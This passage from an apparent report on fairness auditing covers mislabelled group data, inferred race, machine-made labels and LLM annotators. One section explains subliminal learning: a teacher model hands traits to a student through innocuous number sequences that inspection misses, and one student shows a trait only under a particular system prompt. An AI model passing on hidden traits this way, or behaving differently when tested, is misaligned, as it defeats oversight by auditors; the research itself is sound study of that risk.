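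The disparity in this case arose entirely in the audit, not in the training data or the software. A second urban transcriber would probably have made the same corrections, so high agreement between the two would have been falsely reassuring. An audit therefore needs a record of how its own reference labels were produced, including who the labellers were, what instructions they received and whether anyone checked their work against the original recordings.

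## Sorting people into groups

The urban transcribers in India distorted an audit through its reference labels. The group variable A can also distort an audit. Somebody had to record it, like any other column in a dataset, so its codes may be wrong, its categories may be too broad, and for many people the value may be missing or only a guess.

### A column that mixed men and women

The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counted 35 fairness articles that used it, which put it behind only UCI Adult and COMPAS. It has no separate column for sex. One column combines sex with marital status, and the original code table, which *SAFES* (2024) reprints, seemed to assign every code to a single sex:

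| Code | Meaning in the original table |
|---|---|
| 1 | Man, divorced or separated |
| 2 | Woman, divorced, separated or married |
| 3 | Man, single |
| 4 | Man, married or widowed |
| 5 | Woman, single |

Researchers worked out each borrower's sex by grouping the codes. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counted 310 women and 690 men this way and treated women as the protected group.

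In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction based on German-language sources. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the corrected data, *South German Credit* (2019), states that "sex cannot be recovered from the variable" because code 2 covers both single men and non-single women. It adds that widows are hard to classify because the code table does not list them in any female category.

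So the 310 "women" include everyone with code 2, among them an unknown number of single men. This would usually make a gap between the sexes look smaller. If 40% of the supposed women were men, and a model treated them like other men, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6. The resulting fairness score would look normal, and a better model or larger test could not separate the men from the women.

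Another error in the same table is easier to repair. The codes for foreign workers were swapped, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* considers this harmless for numerical results, since a model uses the codes, not their names. The size of a gap between the groups is indeed unaffected, but an auditor who relied on the old table and reported that the model disadvantaged foreign workers would have named the wrong group.

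Researchers kept using the sex variable after the correction. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) split the column into sex and marital status. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) also treat sex as known. Software may be part of the reason. According to its documentation, AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, labels borrowers "Female" or "Male" by default and drops the original column, so a researcher who loads the data this way may never see the code table. The mistake does not prevent an audit by age, which the dataset records in years.

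### Gaps that cancel inside a broad category

Even correct codes can hide a disparity if one code covers people whom the model treats differently. Suppose the hospital network compares a reference group with a broad category that contains two subgroups:

| | Reference group | Subgroup 1 | Subgroup 2 | Subgroups merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In need | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| – of these, flagged | 800 | 95 | 65 | 160 |
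| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Not in need | 3,000 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| – of these, flagged | 300 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The merged category satisfies equalized odds exactly, yet the model misses 35% of the patients in need in subgroup 2 and only 5% in subgroup 1. The merged true positive rate is an average of the two subgroups' rates, weighted by how many people in need each contains. At another hospital, where subgroup 2 made up three-quarters of the people in need, the same model would have a merged rate of 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.725, and an auditor would report a gap of 7.5 percentage points even though the model treated each subgroup just as it did before.

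The same thing happens with real categories, though the gaps rarely cancel out so exactly. Emergency patients at one Boston hospital can register as "Asian" or as a more specific group, such as "Asian – Chinese". In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used 418,000 visits by these patients to compare four broad racial groups with 26 finer ones. They trained models to predict three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or rapid transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. They scored each model on four measures, including false positive and false negative rates.

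For 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied more among the finer groups inside a broad category than among the broad categories, in some cases more than twice as much. On several combinations, the five subgroups of Asian patients differed from one another more than Asian, Black, white and Hispanic patients did, and Korean and Southeast Asian patients were often the outliers. Small groups give noisier estimates, which alone could have produced this pattern, but the pattern remained when the researchers shrank the broad groups to about the size of the finer ones and repeated the comparison.

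Some of the variation reflects how common each outcome was. Brazilian patients, whom the study classed as white in line with census guidelines, were admitted to hospital less often than white patients as a whole. The model underestimated their risk, so it missed more of those who were admitted and wrongly flagged fewer of the rest. But the models' ability to rank patients by risk also varied within the broad categories, and those differences did not follow the outcome rates.

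The study covers one hospital, and its finer groups are incomplete because in 39% of visits by Asian patients, the patient had chosen only "Asian". In other datasets, people may have given finer answers that were then lost during data preparation. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), by Simson, Fabris and colleagues, presents a collection of 44 fairness datasets. Because many fairness methods accept only two groups, the collection's software merges group values into a majority and a minority by default when it converts a dataset to binary form, though users can change this setting. A provenance auditor should therefore ask for the group column both as people filled it in and as the developer used it.

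### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Many organisations never ask about race. Auditors can estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in a certain area. Multiplying each share by the relative likelihood of living there gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is 1.6/2.2, or 73%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

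*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) describes two prominent uses of BISG. Meta, the owner of Facebook, adopted a privacy-protecting version after the US government sued it over housing advertisements. Researchers used BISG to study racial differences in tax audits because the Internal Revenue Service does not record taxpayers' race.

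The probabilities can yield limits on a disparity. Suppose an agency flags benefit claims for investigation, and its 2,000 claimants fall into two equal sets, one with a 20% probability of being Black and the other with 80%. The auditor sees only the last row of this invented table:

| | Probability 20% | Probability 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Black claimants flagged | 40 of 200 | 240 of 800 |
| Other claimants flagged | 80 of 800 | 40 of 200 |
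| All claimants flagged | 12% | 28% |

The agency flags 28% of Black claimants and 12% of the others, a true gap of 16 percentage points. One way to estimate the gap is to include everyone in both groups' averages, weighted by their probability of belonging to each group. This gives 24.8% and 15.2%, a gap of 9.6 points. The other way is to plot flagging rates against the probability of being Black, draw a straight line through them, and extend it to probabilities of 0 and 1. The rate rises by 16 points as the probability rises by 0.6, so the estimated gap is 16/0.6 = 26.7 points.

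It is no accident that the truth lies between these figures. Let f be 1 for a flagged person, B be 1 for a Black person, and b be the inferred probability. Elzayn and colleagues prove that, in a large sample,

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(f, B | b)] / Var(B)

straight-line estimate = true gap + E[Cov(f, b | B)] / Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if the agency flags Black claimants more often than other claimants with the same inferred probability. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the agency flags those with a higher inferred probability more often, perhaps because it targets certain neighbourhoods. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is a lower limit on the true gap and the straight-line estimate is an upper limit. When both are negative, the weighted estimate is the upper limit and the straight-line estimate is the lower. If one is positive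 and the other negative, both estimates are too high or both are too low.

To check the signs, an auditor must know the actual race of at least some people. Meta worked with a survey company that asked users directly, and the tax researchers matched taxpayers to voter registration records. On voter data and COMPAS, the new limits were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods that did not use such a sample.

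These limits allow for uncertainty about each person's race, but they are valid only if the probabilities are correct for the people in the audit and the sample with known race comes from the same population. Registered voters may differ from other taxpayers, and people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. For a true positive rate, the probabilities must be correct among people with Y = 1. If Y = 1 means a recorded illness, for example, census figures for a whole neighbourhood might not describe the patients who have it. An auditor who uses inferred race therefore needs to know where the surname table, the addresses and the sample came from.

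### What to report when membership is missing

A report should at least state how many people have no recorded group, but that figure alone does not show how much the missing data matter. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) simulates audits on four prediction tasks from Folktables, the census datasets that Ding and colleagues built. Each audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model and recommended one. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels from those methods and checked whether the recommendation changed.

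The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. It changed more often, 53.8% of the time, when the audit was rerun with every label present and a different random seed. With no labels, it changed 60.2% of the time, partly because some methods became identical and an alphabetical tie-breaker chose among them. Counting identical methods as one lowered that rate to 43.7%.

These results do not mean that missing labels are harmless. Tomar hid labels only from the methods and kept them all for measuring the gaps, which a real auditor could not do. A rerun also drew a different sample of people, so part of the 53.8% comes from the data and not from the randomness of the methods. The simulations are better evidence for the paper's main recommendation, which is to publish each rate next to a baseline. Its proposed standard has nine items:

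| Question | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | Every candidate method; the rule for choosing among them, including tolerances and tie-breakers; which candidates make identical predictions |
| What is the comparison worth? | How much the same rate varies between reruns with all labels present; how many labels were available and how many people's groups are unknown; whether labels are missing at random or more often in some groups |
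| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combined groups, such as Black women, beside those for race and sex alone; accuracy for the worst-off group beside overall accuracy; which group is worst off, and how often that changes |

As Tomar argues, the standard would take little effort to follow, except that an organisation that never had all the labels could rerun its audit with complete labels only for the people whose group it knows. None of the standard's nine items covers how the labels were assigned. A report on the German Credit dataset could satisfy all nine and still compare a group labelled "men" with a group labelled "women" that includes single men.

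### When groups become very small

Finer categories can leave too few people for reliable estimates, which is the usual objection to them. The 95% margin of error for a rate p among n people is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Subgroup 2's true positive rate of 65%, from 100 patients in need, has a margin of about 9 percentage points, so its 15-point shortfall is unlikely to be chance. With 20 patients, the margin would be about 21 points, and the auditor could not tell whether the shortfall was due to chance.

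Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false finding. At the usual 5% level, testing 26 groups would produce about one false finding on average, even if the model treated every group the same. Movva and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. They also trained on only 30% of the data and kept 70% for testing, because more training data no longer improved the models and small groups needed more test cases.

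Merging the small groups makes the margin narrower, but around a rate that may describe nobody. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson had once audited a model that helped an American health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a special hospital. They had put everyone who was neither white nor Black into one group, which combined Asian and American Indian patients, and they came to regard the result as having little use. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), they tried to separate these patients by drawing on information from the whole dataset. Leaving aside their adjustment for treatment, the method starts from an identity:

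miss rate in group a = overall miss rate × P(A = a | Y = 1, Ŷ = 0) / P(A = a | Y = 1).

If a group makes up 6% of missed patients but 3% of all patients in need, its miss rate is twice the overall rate. The auditor can estimate the group's share of patients in need from everyone's medical details, including those of patients whose outcomes are unknown, rather than rely on a handful of missed cases.

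This substantially narrowed the margin for Black patients, even though the relevant cell held only 11 of them. It did not help with the smallest group, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who made up 1.5% of the 3,649 people in the audit, or about 55. The interval for their miss rate still ran from 0 to 1. The researchers had also hoped to use information from 8,449 other patients, but the procedure gave those records a weight of only 0.004.

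The extra precision comes from assuming that, once the auditor knows a patient's medical details, the patient's group adds no information about the outcome. Movva and colleagues found that this assumption failed in Boston, where the relationship between patients' details and outcomes varied among the finer groups in every broad category, for both hospital admission and critical illness. In simulations by Wastvedt and colleagues, the method was robust to violations of the assumption. An auditor should still report the estimates with and without the assumption.

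Other methods search for harmed subgroups that nobody named in advance. Suppose a model finds 90% of the Black men and white women in need, but only 50% of the Black women and white men. With equal numbers in each group, its true positive rate is 70% for both races and both sexes, so separate audits by race and sex would pass it. Kearns and colleagues, who called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, proposed searching a large family of subgroups for the worst violation, with each gap weighted by the subgroup's size. The weighting keeps the audit from constantly flagging tiny groups, but it also makes a 40-point gap affecting 1% of people count the same as a 2-point gap affecting 20%.

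The group that fares worst in a single search may do so by chance. Tomar left out any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data, and still found that the combination of race and sex that fared worst often changed between two runs of an ordinary model that differed only in their random seed. The best check is to repeat the search on fresh data. If that is impossible, an auditor can report how often the same group comes last across reruns. The auditor should still name groups below the minimum size and state that there are too few data to tell how the model treats them. If the organisation keeps people's original categories, a later auditor can combine several years of records and test these groups again, which is impossible if they have all been recorded as "Other".

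## Labels and training text made by other models

Collecting labels from people is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly get them from models. A developer may pay experts to label part of a dataset, train a model on that part and let it label the rest. A language model may replace the paid raters, or people may only check the labels a model suggests. The finished dataset can look the same in each case unless the developer records which labels came from a model.

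### Scoring one model against another model's labels

Medical imaging relies heavily on machine-made labels. In segmentation, a model marks which parts of a scan belong to a structure such as a tumour or a bone. Researchers call expert outlines "gold" labels and machine outlines "silver" labels. They usually measure the match between a model's outline and the reference with the Dice score,

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

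where TP is the number of points that both outlines include, FP the number that only the model includes, and FN the number that only the reference includes. If each outline covers 100 points and they share 90, the score is 180/200 = 0.90.

In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) audited a model that outlines vertebrae and discs in neck scans. They used a public collection of 1,255 scans from Duke University, about 40% of which have expert labels. A researcher without medical training drafted the outlines for these scans, and a radiologist revised them. The collection's creators labeled the other scans with their own model, and nobody reviewed its outlines.

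The audited model learned from 318 expert-labelled and 480 machine-labelled scans, a realistic mixture. To compare the two kinds of reference, the researchers needed both for the same scans, but the collection provides only one per scan. They therefore trained a second model on expert labels alone and had it outline 76 test scans that already had expert labels. Then they scored the first model's predictions twice:

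| Same predictions on 76 scans | Expert labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Gap between best and worst age group (medians) | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Corrected p-value for age, three groups | 0.27 | 0.026 |
| Significant group differences | 0 of 63 tests | 11 of 63 tests |

The average rose because the two models had learned from some of the same expert labels and made similar mistakes. If both wrongly include the same piece of tissue, the error is scored as correct when one model's labels are the reference. The collection's own machine labels appear to have the same effect. On the full test set of 76 expert-labelled and 152 machine-labelled scans, the model averaged 0.947, which implies an average of about 0.972 on the machine-labelled ones.

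All 11 significant results were comparisons by age, and they are overlapping tests of one pattern. The age gap was smaller with machine labels and clinically negligible with either reference. Juni and colleagues explain that it became significant because variation within groups fell about fourfold, which made a tiny but consistent difference detectable. They call this "false confidence". The oldest patients had the lowest scores under both references, probably because degeneration makes older necks harder to outline.

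The fall in variation cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap shrank slightly more than the standard deviation did. The test also compares the ranks of the scores, so it would give the same result if all differences shrank equally. The machine labels must have removed more of the variation unrelated to age than of the age trend, which the standard deviations alone do not show. The two audits also differ less than the counts of 0 and 11 suggest. Without the correction for multiple testing, the p-values for age would be about 0.03 and 0.003, so there was some hint of a difference with the expert labels too. With only 76 scans, including about 20 from Black patients, the audit against expert labels could have missed modest gaps. The audit against machine labels instead measured whether two models agree less about older patients.

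Under a different fairness measure, the researchers counted every score above 0.8 as a success. All 76 scans succeeded against the machine labels, so the age groups had equal success rates. An auditor using those labels could therefore have reported either perfect fairness or a significant disparity by age, depending on the measure.

### When machine labels enlarge the gap

Scoring a breast-scan model against machine labels made an age disparity look larger. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used scans from 1,506 patients, with both an expert and a machine outline of each tumour. They trained a model on expert labels, with equal numbers of patients from three age groups. Against expert labels, its average score was 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for those aged 55 or over,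 a gap of 0.040. Against machine labels, the scores were 0.694 and 0.750, a gap of 0.056, which is 40% larger.

The two studies differ in where the labelling model came from. The breast collection's labelling model had learned from an outside dataset, so its errors were not close copies of the audited model's errors. They fell mainly on younger patients, whose outlines reached a Dice score of 0.8 against the expert outlines at only about 70% of the rate for older patients. In the neck scans, the labelling model and the audited model shared training data. An auditor who has only the scores cannot tell which situation applies, and so cannot tell whether machine labels have exaggerated a gap or hidden it.

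Using machine labels for training did more harm than using them only for scoring. When Parikh and colleagues trained a model on machine labels and tested it against expert labels, the age gap was 0.066, which is 66% larger than for the model trained on expert labels. The remaining gap seems to come mostly from the scans, since it was still 0.036 when each age group had the same mix of easy and hard cases.

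Another of their experiments is less convincing. They replaced some expert labels for either younger or older patients with machine labels and reported no meaningful effect on fairness. But they replaced labels only for scans on which experts had already judged the machine outline good, and the gap still rose to 0.057 when they replaced older patients' labels.

Most datasets do not have two labels per scan, and *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* proposes a check for those that don't. It repeatedly trains a model on part of the dataset, has it draw outlines on the remaining images, and counts the points where a confident prediction contradicts the label. If contradictions are more common in one group, or if that group's outlines are consistently too wide or too tight, an auditor should inspect that group's labels. The check is a proxy, because the model's own errors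 can produce the same pattern. It may also miss consistent errors in machine labels, since a new model can learn to reproduce them. A small set of expert labels is safer. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) shows how an auditor can combine such a set with many unlabelled records to get more precise estimates.

### Language models as raters

Researchers who study text increasingly use language models to label it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on this practice in computational social science. Only 8 argued against it, and many recommended it without rigorous checks of the model's labels.

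*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* measured demographic bias in more than 4 million labels from 19 models. One experiment put names associated with different ethnic groups into 211 otherwise identical short biographies, then asked yes-or-no questions about the person. The differences were consistent in direction but mostly small. Eighteen models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined than people with white names, by 6 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Eighteen also rated them as more aggressive, but by only 1.2 points on average, and the difference was significant in one.

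Dialect had much larger effects. A second experiment presented the same content in Standard American English and in African American English (AAE):

| Question about the text or its writer | Average change in "yes" answers for AAE | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
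| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, and the researcher constructed the dialect versions from a list of grammatical features. Convention can't justify the toxicity result, because the content was the same in both versions, though some people might use it to defend the first result, which concerned professional tone.

In the hiring experiment with names, all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names. The study suggests that developers may have trained their models against discrimination based on such names because it is well known and easy to test. An auditor who changed only the names would conclude that the models favoured minority applicants, and would miss the penalty for dialect.

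The usual safeguard is to compare a small sample of the model's labels with human ones. With 200 texts from each of two groups and "yes" rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 10 percentage points. Such a sample would reveal the largest dialect effects but not most of the name effects. The comparison also requires human labels without the same bias, and the human labels on the tweets that Sap and colleagues studied had that bias.

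*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* found more reassuring results when it compared about 75,000 labels from three language models with those of human raters whose gender, race and education were known. The models' chance of agreeing with a rater ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across demographic groups. The models agreed more with white raters in one dataset and less in another. Disagreement among the human raters predicted the models' agreement with them far better than the raters' demographics did.

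These findings are compatible because one study varied who was described or who was writing, while the other varied whose opinion the model was supposed to match. A model can agree equally often with Black and white raters and still judge texts in AAE more harshly, particularly if both groups of raters do too. To learn whether machine labels are fair to writers, developers therefore need to test the model on matched texts as well as measure its agreement with raters.

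A model may also react to a writer's background without being told about it. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) had a language model grade essays and guess whether each writer was a native English speaker. The model's scoring errors for non-native writers increased when it guessed correctly, although in one set of essays they decreased.

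Asking the model several times does little to improve accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that copies of one model make related errors, so a majority vote among them helps less than it would if the errors were independent. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) trained small classifiers on machine labels and found that removing uncertain labels or combining several sets of labels recovered only 60–75% of the performance lost by not using human labels.

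### People who check a model's suggestions

Many developers have people approve or correct machine labels. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues describe a broad shift towards this practice and point out that people can only spot-check datasets with millions of items. Even when people check every item, the machine's labels influence their decisions.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested whether a model's suggestions change the labels people choose. They had 410 online workers assign themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to quotations from community conversations. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, these majority labels overlapped 40% with those of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and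 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase.

The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. Workers without suggestions found 4 quotations in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while workers with suggestions found 19. The suggestions also made GPT-4 seem much better at labelling, although the model had not changed. Its average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Workers with suggestions did not finish the task any faster.

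The labels were matters of interpretation, so some suggestions may have improved the workers' answers. But Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that people also accept suggestions that are plainly wrong. Their 2,784 participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't have to. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect.

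High agreement among the people who check labels is weak evidence that the labels are right when those people have seen suggested labels. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, highlighting the suggested labels raised unanimous agreement from 8% to 38%. A provenance auditor should ask whether raters saw a suggestion before they answered, which model made it and how much extra work it took to disagree. A developer can measure the suggestions' influence by having some people label a random sample without them.

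### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The machine-made errors described so far are in the labels themselves, where a careful reader could in principle find them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass from one language model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They called this *subliminal learning* and later published the work in *Nature*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction. Finally, the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

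*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a replication with Qwen2.5-7B in which the original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose them in 2.9%, and a student trained on numbers from the teacher that favored cats chose them in 91.1%.

The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as the same model. A model's behaviour is determined by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the shared starting model. Following *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), write the teacher's parameters as θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction in which acquiring the trait moved the teacher (with length 1) and ε is the distance. If a training step changes the student's parameters by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

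‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ).

For a small enough step, this is negative whenever δ · Δ is positive, that is, when the step points at least partly in the teacher's direction. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on *any* of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting point in such a direction. A student trained to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore acquire some of the teacher's other traits. In their tests, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points.

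Later work shows that a shared starting model makes transfer much stronger but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number sequences and counted those that favoured the target animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median increase among those students |
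|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increases are percentage-point changes in the probability of naming the animal. Most of these models were very small, and the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student's general use of language got worse. Developers also train students on a teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its finished text. Tang and colleagues found transfer with that method in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the signal was less hidden because the probabilities covered animal names, and removing those names sharply reduced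 the transfer where this was tested.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with certain settings of LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a smaller model, so Nief and colleagues' title is too strong in calling the effect an artifact of LoRA.

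Nief and colleagues trained one student with a standard opening instruction that told the student it was Qwen. When tested with the same instruction, it named wolves in 50.4% of its answers. With no instruction, it did so in only 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. An auditor who tested the student without the instruction would have missed most of its preference for wolves.

### Why clean content is not enough

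Reading the training data would not have revealed these preferences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a wider class of "covert influence", in which a human reader, or a language model asked to look for bias, finds little or no trace of it in the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same kind of random noise to the parameters of teacher and student strengthened the transfer, by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. This suggests that readers miss the signal because it depends on accidental features of the teacher's parameters and has no meaning they could recognise.

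An auditor may learn more from the data's statistics than from reading the data. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had about the same frequencies as those in the teacher's answers. These preserved 40–92% of the transfer in one family of models and 5–36% in another. But an auditor would have to know which model produced the numbers to tell how its frequencies differed from normal.

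A biased model can pass on its bias by selecting training data, even if people wrote every record. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called logit-linear selection, in which a model instructed to have a bias scores existing records, and the developer trains a student model on those that best match the biased model's preferences. A provenance record should therefore name the models that filtered the data as well as those that generated them.

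These experiments mostly tested preferences for things like animals, trees, colours and bands, and they did not compare a student's errors across groups of people. They are evidence that traits can pass between models through unrelated data, but it remains to be tested whether a prejudice against a dialect would pass through number sequences in the same way. If it did, an output test could still detect it if the auditor thought to test for that prejudice under the right conditions. Knowing which teacher the developer used would help the auditor choose the tests.

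Testing the teacher's behaviour would not fully show what it might pass on to a student. Tang and colleagues gave several teachers a preference for bears by training them on different sets of documents. Teachers whose documents stated the preference at the beginning were about as biased as those whose documents stated it at the end, but they passed on much less of the preference. To predict the student's behaviour, an auditor would also need to examine the teacher's training data. Those data are often secret, and Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing the Data Trail* that training on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources.

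## Testing a finished model against outside evidence

Developers often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can examine only the finished model. Even when the data are available, testing the model has the advantage of measuring the decisions that people receive, which depend on settings and staff as well as on training. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold that the company recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the default, 80%, and that customers probably did too. A complete history of the training photographs would not have settled this dispute, because it was about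 the software's settings.

Output tests can also lead to repairs. After outside researchers found that IBM's software often misjudged the gender of dark-skinned women, IBM retrained it on more representative data and reportedly cut its error rate for them almost tenfold, according to Bakalar and colleagues.

An auditor can avoid biased reference labels by using evidence from outside the developer's records, such as a randomized experiment, a new expert judgment, or a pair of test cases that differ only in a name.

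### Résumés with randomly assigned ages

Economists measure discrimination by sending employers invented applications that differ in only one characteristic. In an experiment on age published in 2019, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The jobs were in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security. Employers called back 19% of the applicants who were about 30 years old and 14% of those who were about 50 or 65.

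The researchers had given applicants of different ages comparable skills and experience, so without discrimination the callback rates should have been equal. In ordinary hiring records, a gap like this might instead mean that the younger applicants were better qualified.

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used these records to test a common fairness remedy. They imagined a firm that trains a model to imitate its past callback decisions. To remove the age gap, the firm rebalances the training data by randomly deleting older applicants who received no callback, until both age groups have the same callback rate. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and had it select the top 16% of applicants. They then subtracted the false positive rate for older applicants from the rate for younger ones, so a positive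 difference means the model favours younger applicants.

| Training labels | Test labels | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded callbacks | Recorded callbacks | +0.038 |
| Recorded callbacks, rebalanced | Recorded callbacks | −0.031 |
| Recorded callbacks, rebalanced | Repaired | +0.042 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +0.017 |

The second and third rows describe the same training method. Rebalancing had overcorrected slightly in favour of older applicants when judged by the recorded callbacks, but the model still favoured younger applicants when judged by the repaired labels. A neural network trained on the rebalanced data had a larger gap on the repaired labels, 0.095.

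To repair the labels, Sariola and colleagues train another random forest to predict callbacks from an applicant's résumé and age group. For each résumé x, this model predicts the chance of a callback twice, once as if the applicant were younger and once as if the applicant were older. The difference,

τ̂(x) = Ŷ(x, younger) − Ŷ(x, older),

estimates how much youth helps someone with that résumé. The algorithm then changes labels two at a time. One younger applicant's callback becomes a rejection, and one older applicant's rejection becomes a callback. It starts with the people for whom age seems to have mattered most and stops when the callback rates are equal. (The printed pseudocode selects the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect, but the paper's reasoning implies the largest, so anyone reusing the method should check this step.)

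Applied to the whole dataset, this rule would change about 408 labels in each age group, or 2% of all labels, and leave both groups with a callback rate of 15.6%. A few changes can have a large effect if the model selected many of the people whose labels change. In an example from the paper, a model wrongly selects 30 of 100 younger applicants labeled "no" and 20 of 100 older ones, so the groups' false positive rates differ by 0.10. The repair changes 20 younger applicants to "no", 15 of whom the model had selected, which raises the younger group's rate to 45/120, or 0.375. It also changes 20 older applicants to "yes", 15 of whom the model had selected, which lowers the older group's rate to 5/80, or 0.0625, and widens the gap to 0.31.

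Randomization justifies equal callback rates for the two groups, but it does not determine what that rate should be or which labels to change. Raising older applicants to the younger group's rate would change about 1,190 labels, and lowering younger applicants to the older group's rate would change about 620. Within each group, a model selects the applicants whose labels change, but models predicted these callbacks poorly. The random forest trained on the recorded callbacks scored only 0.576 at ranking applicants, where 0.5 is chance.

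The repairing model and the audited model may also make the same mistakes, as the two models of neck scans did, because both are random forests trained on the same kind of records. If a younger applicant's predicted chances depend heavily on youth, the repair is likely to remove the callback, and the audited model is likely to give the applicant a high score. This could exaggerate the gap of 0.042. It could also make the model with the gap of 0.017 look better than it is, since the same procedure produced its training labels and its test labels.

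An auditor could avoid choosing labels by testing for demographic parity. This test is sound here because the experiment made the age groups equally qualified on average, so a fair model should select them at equal rates.

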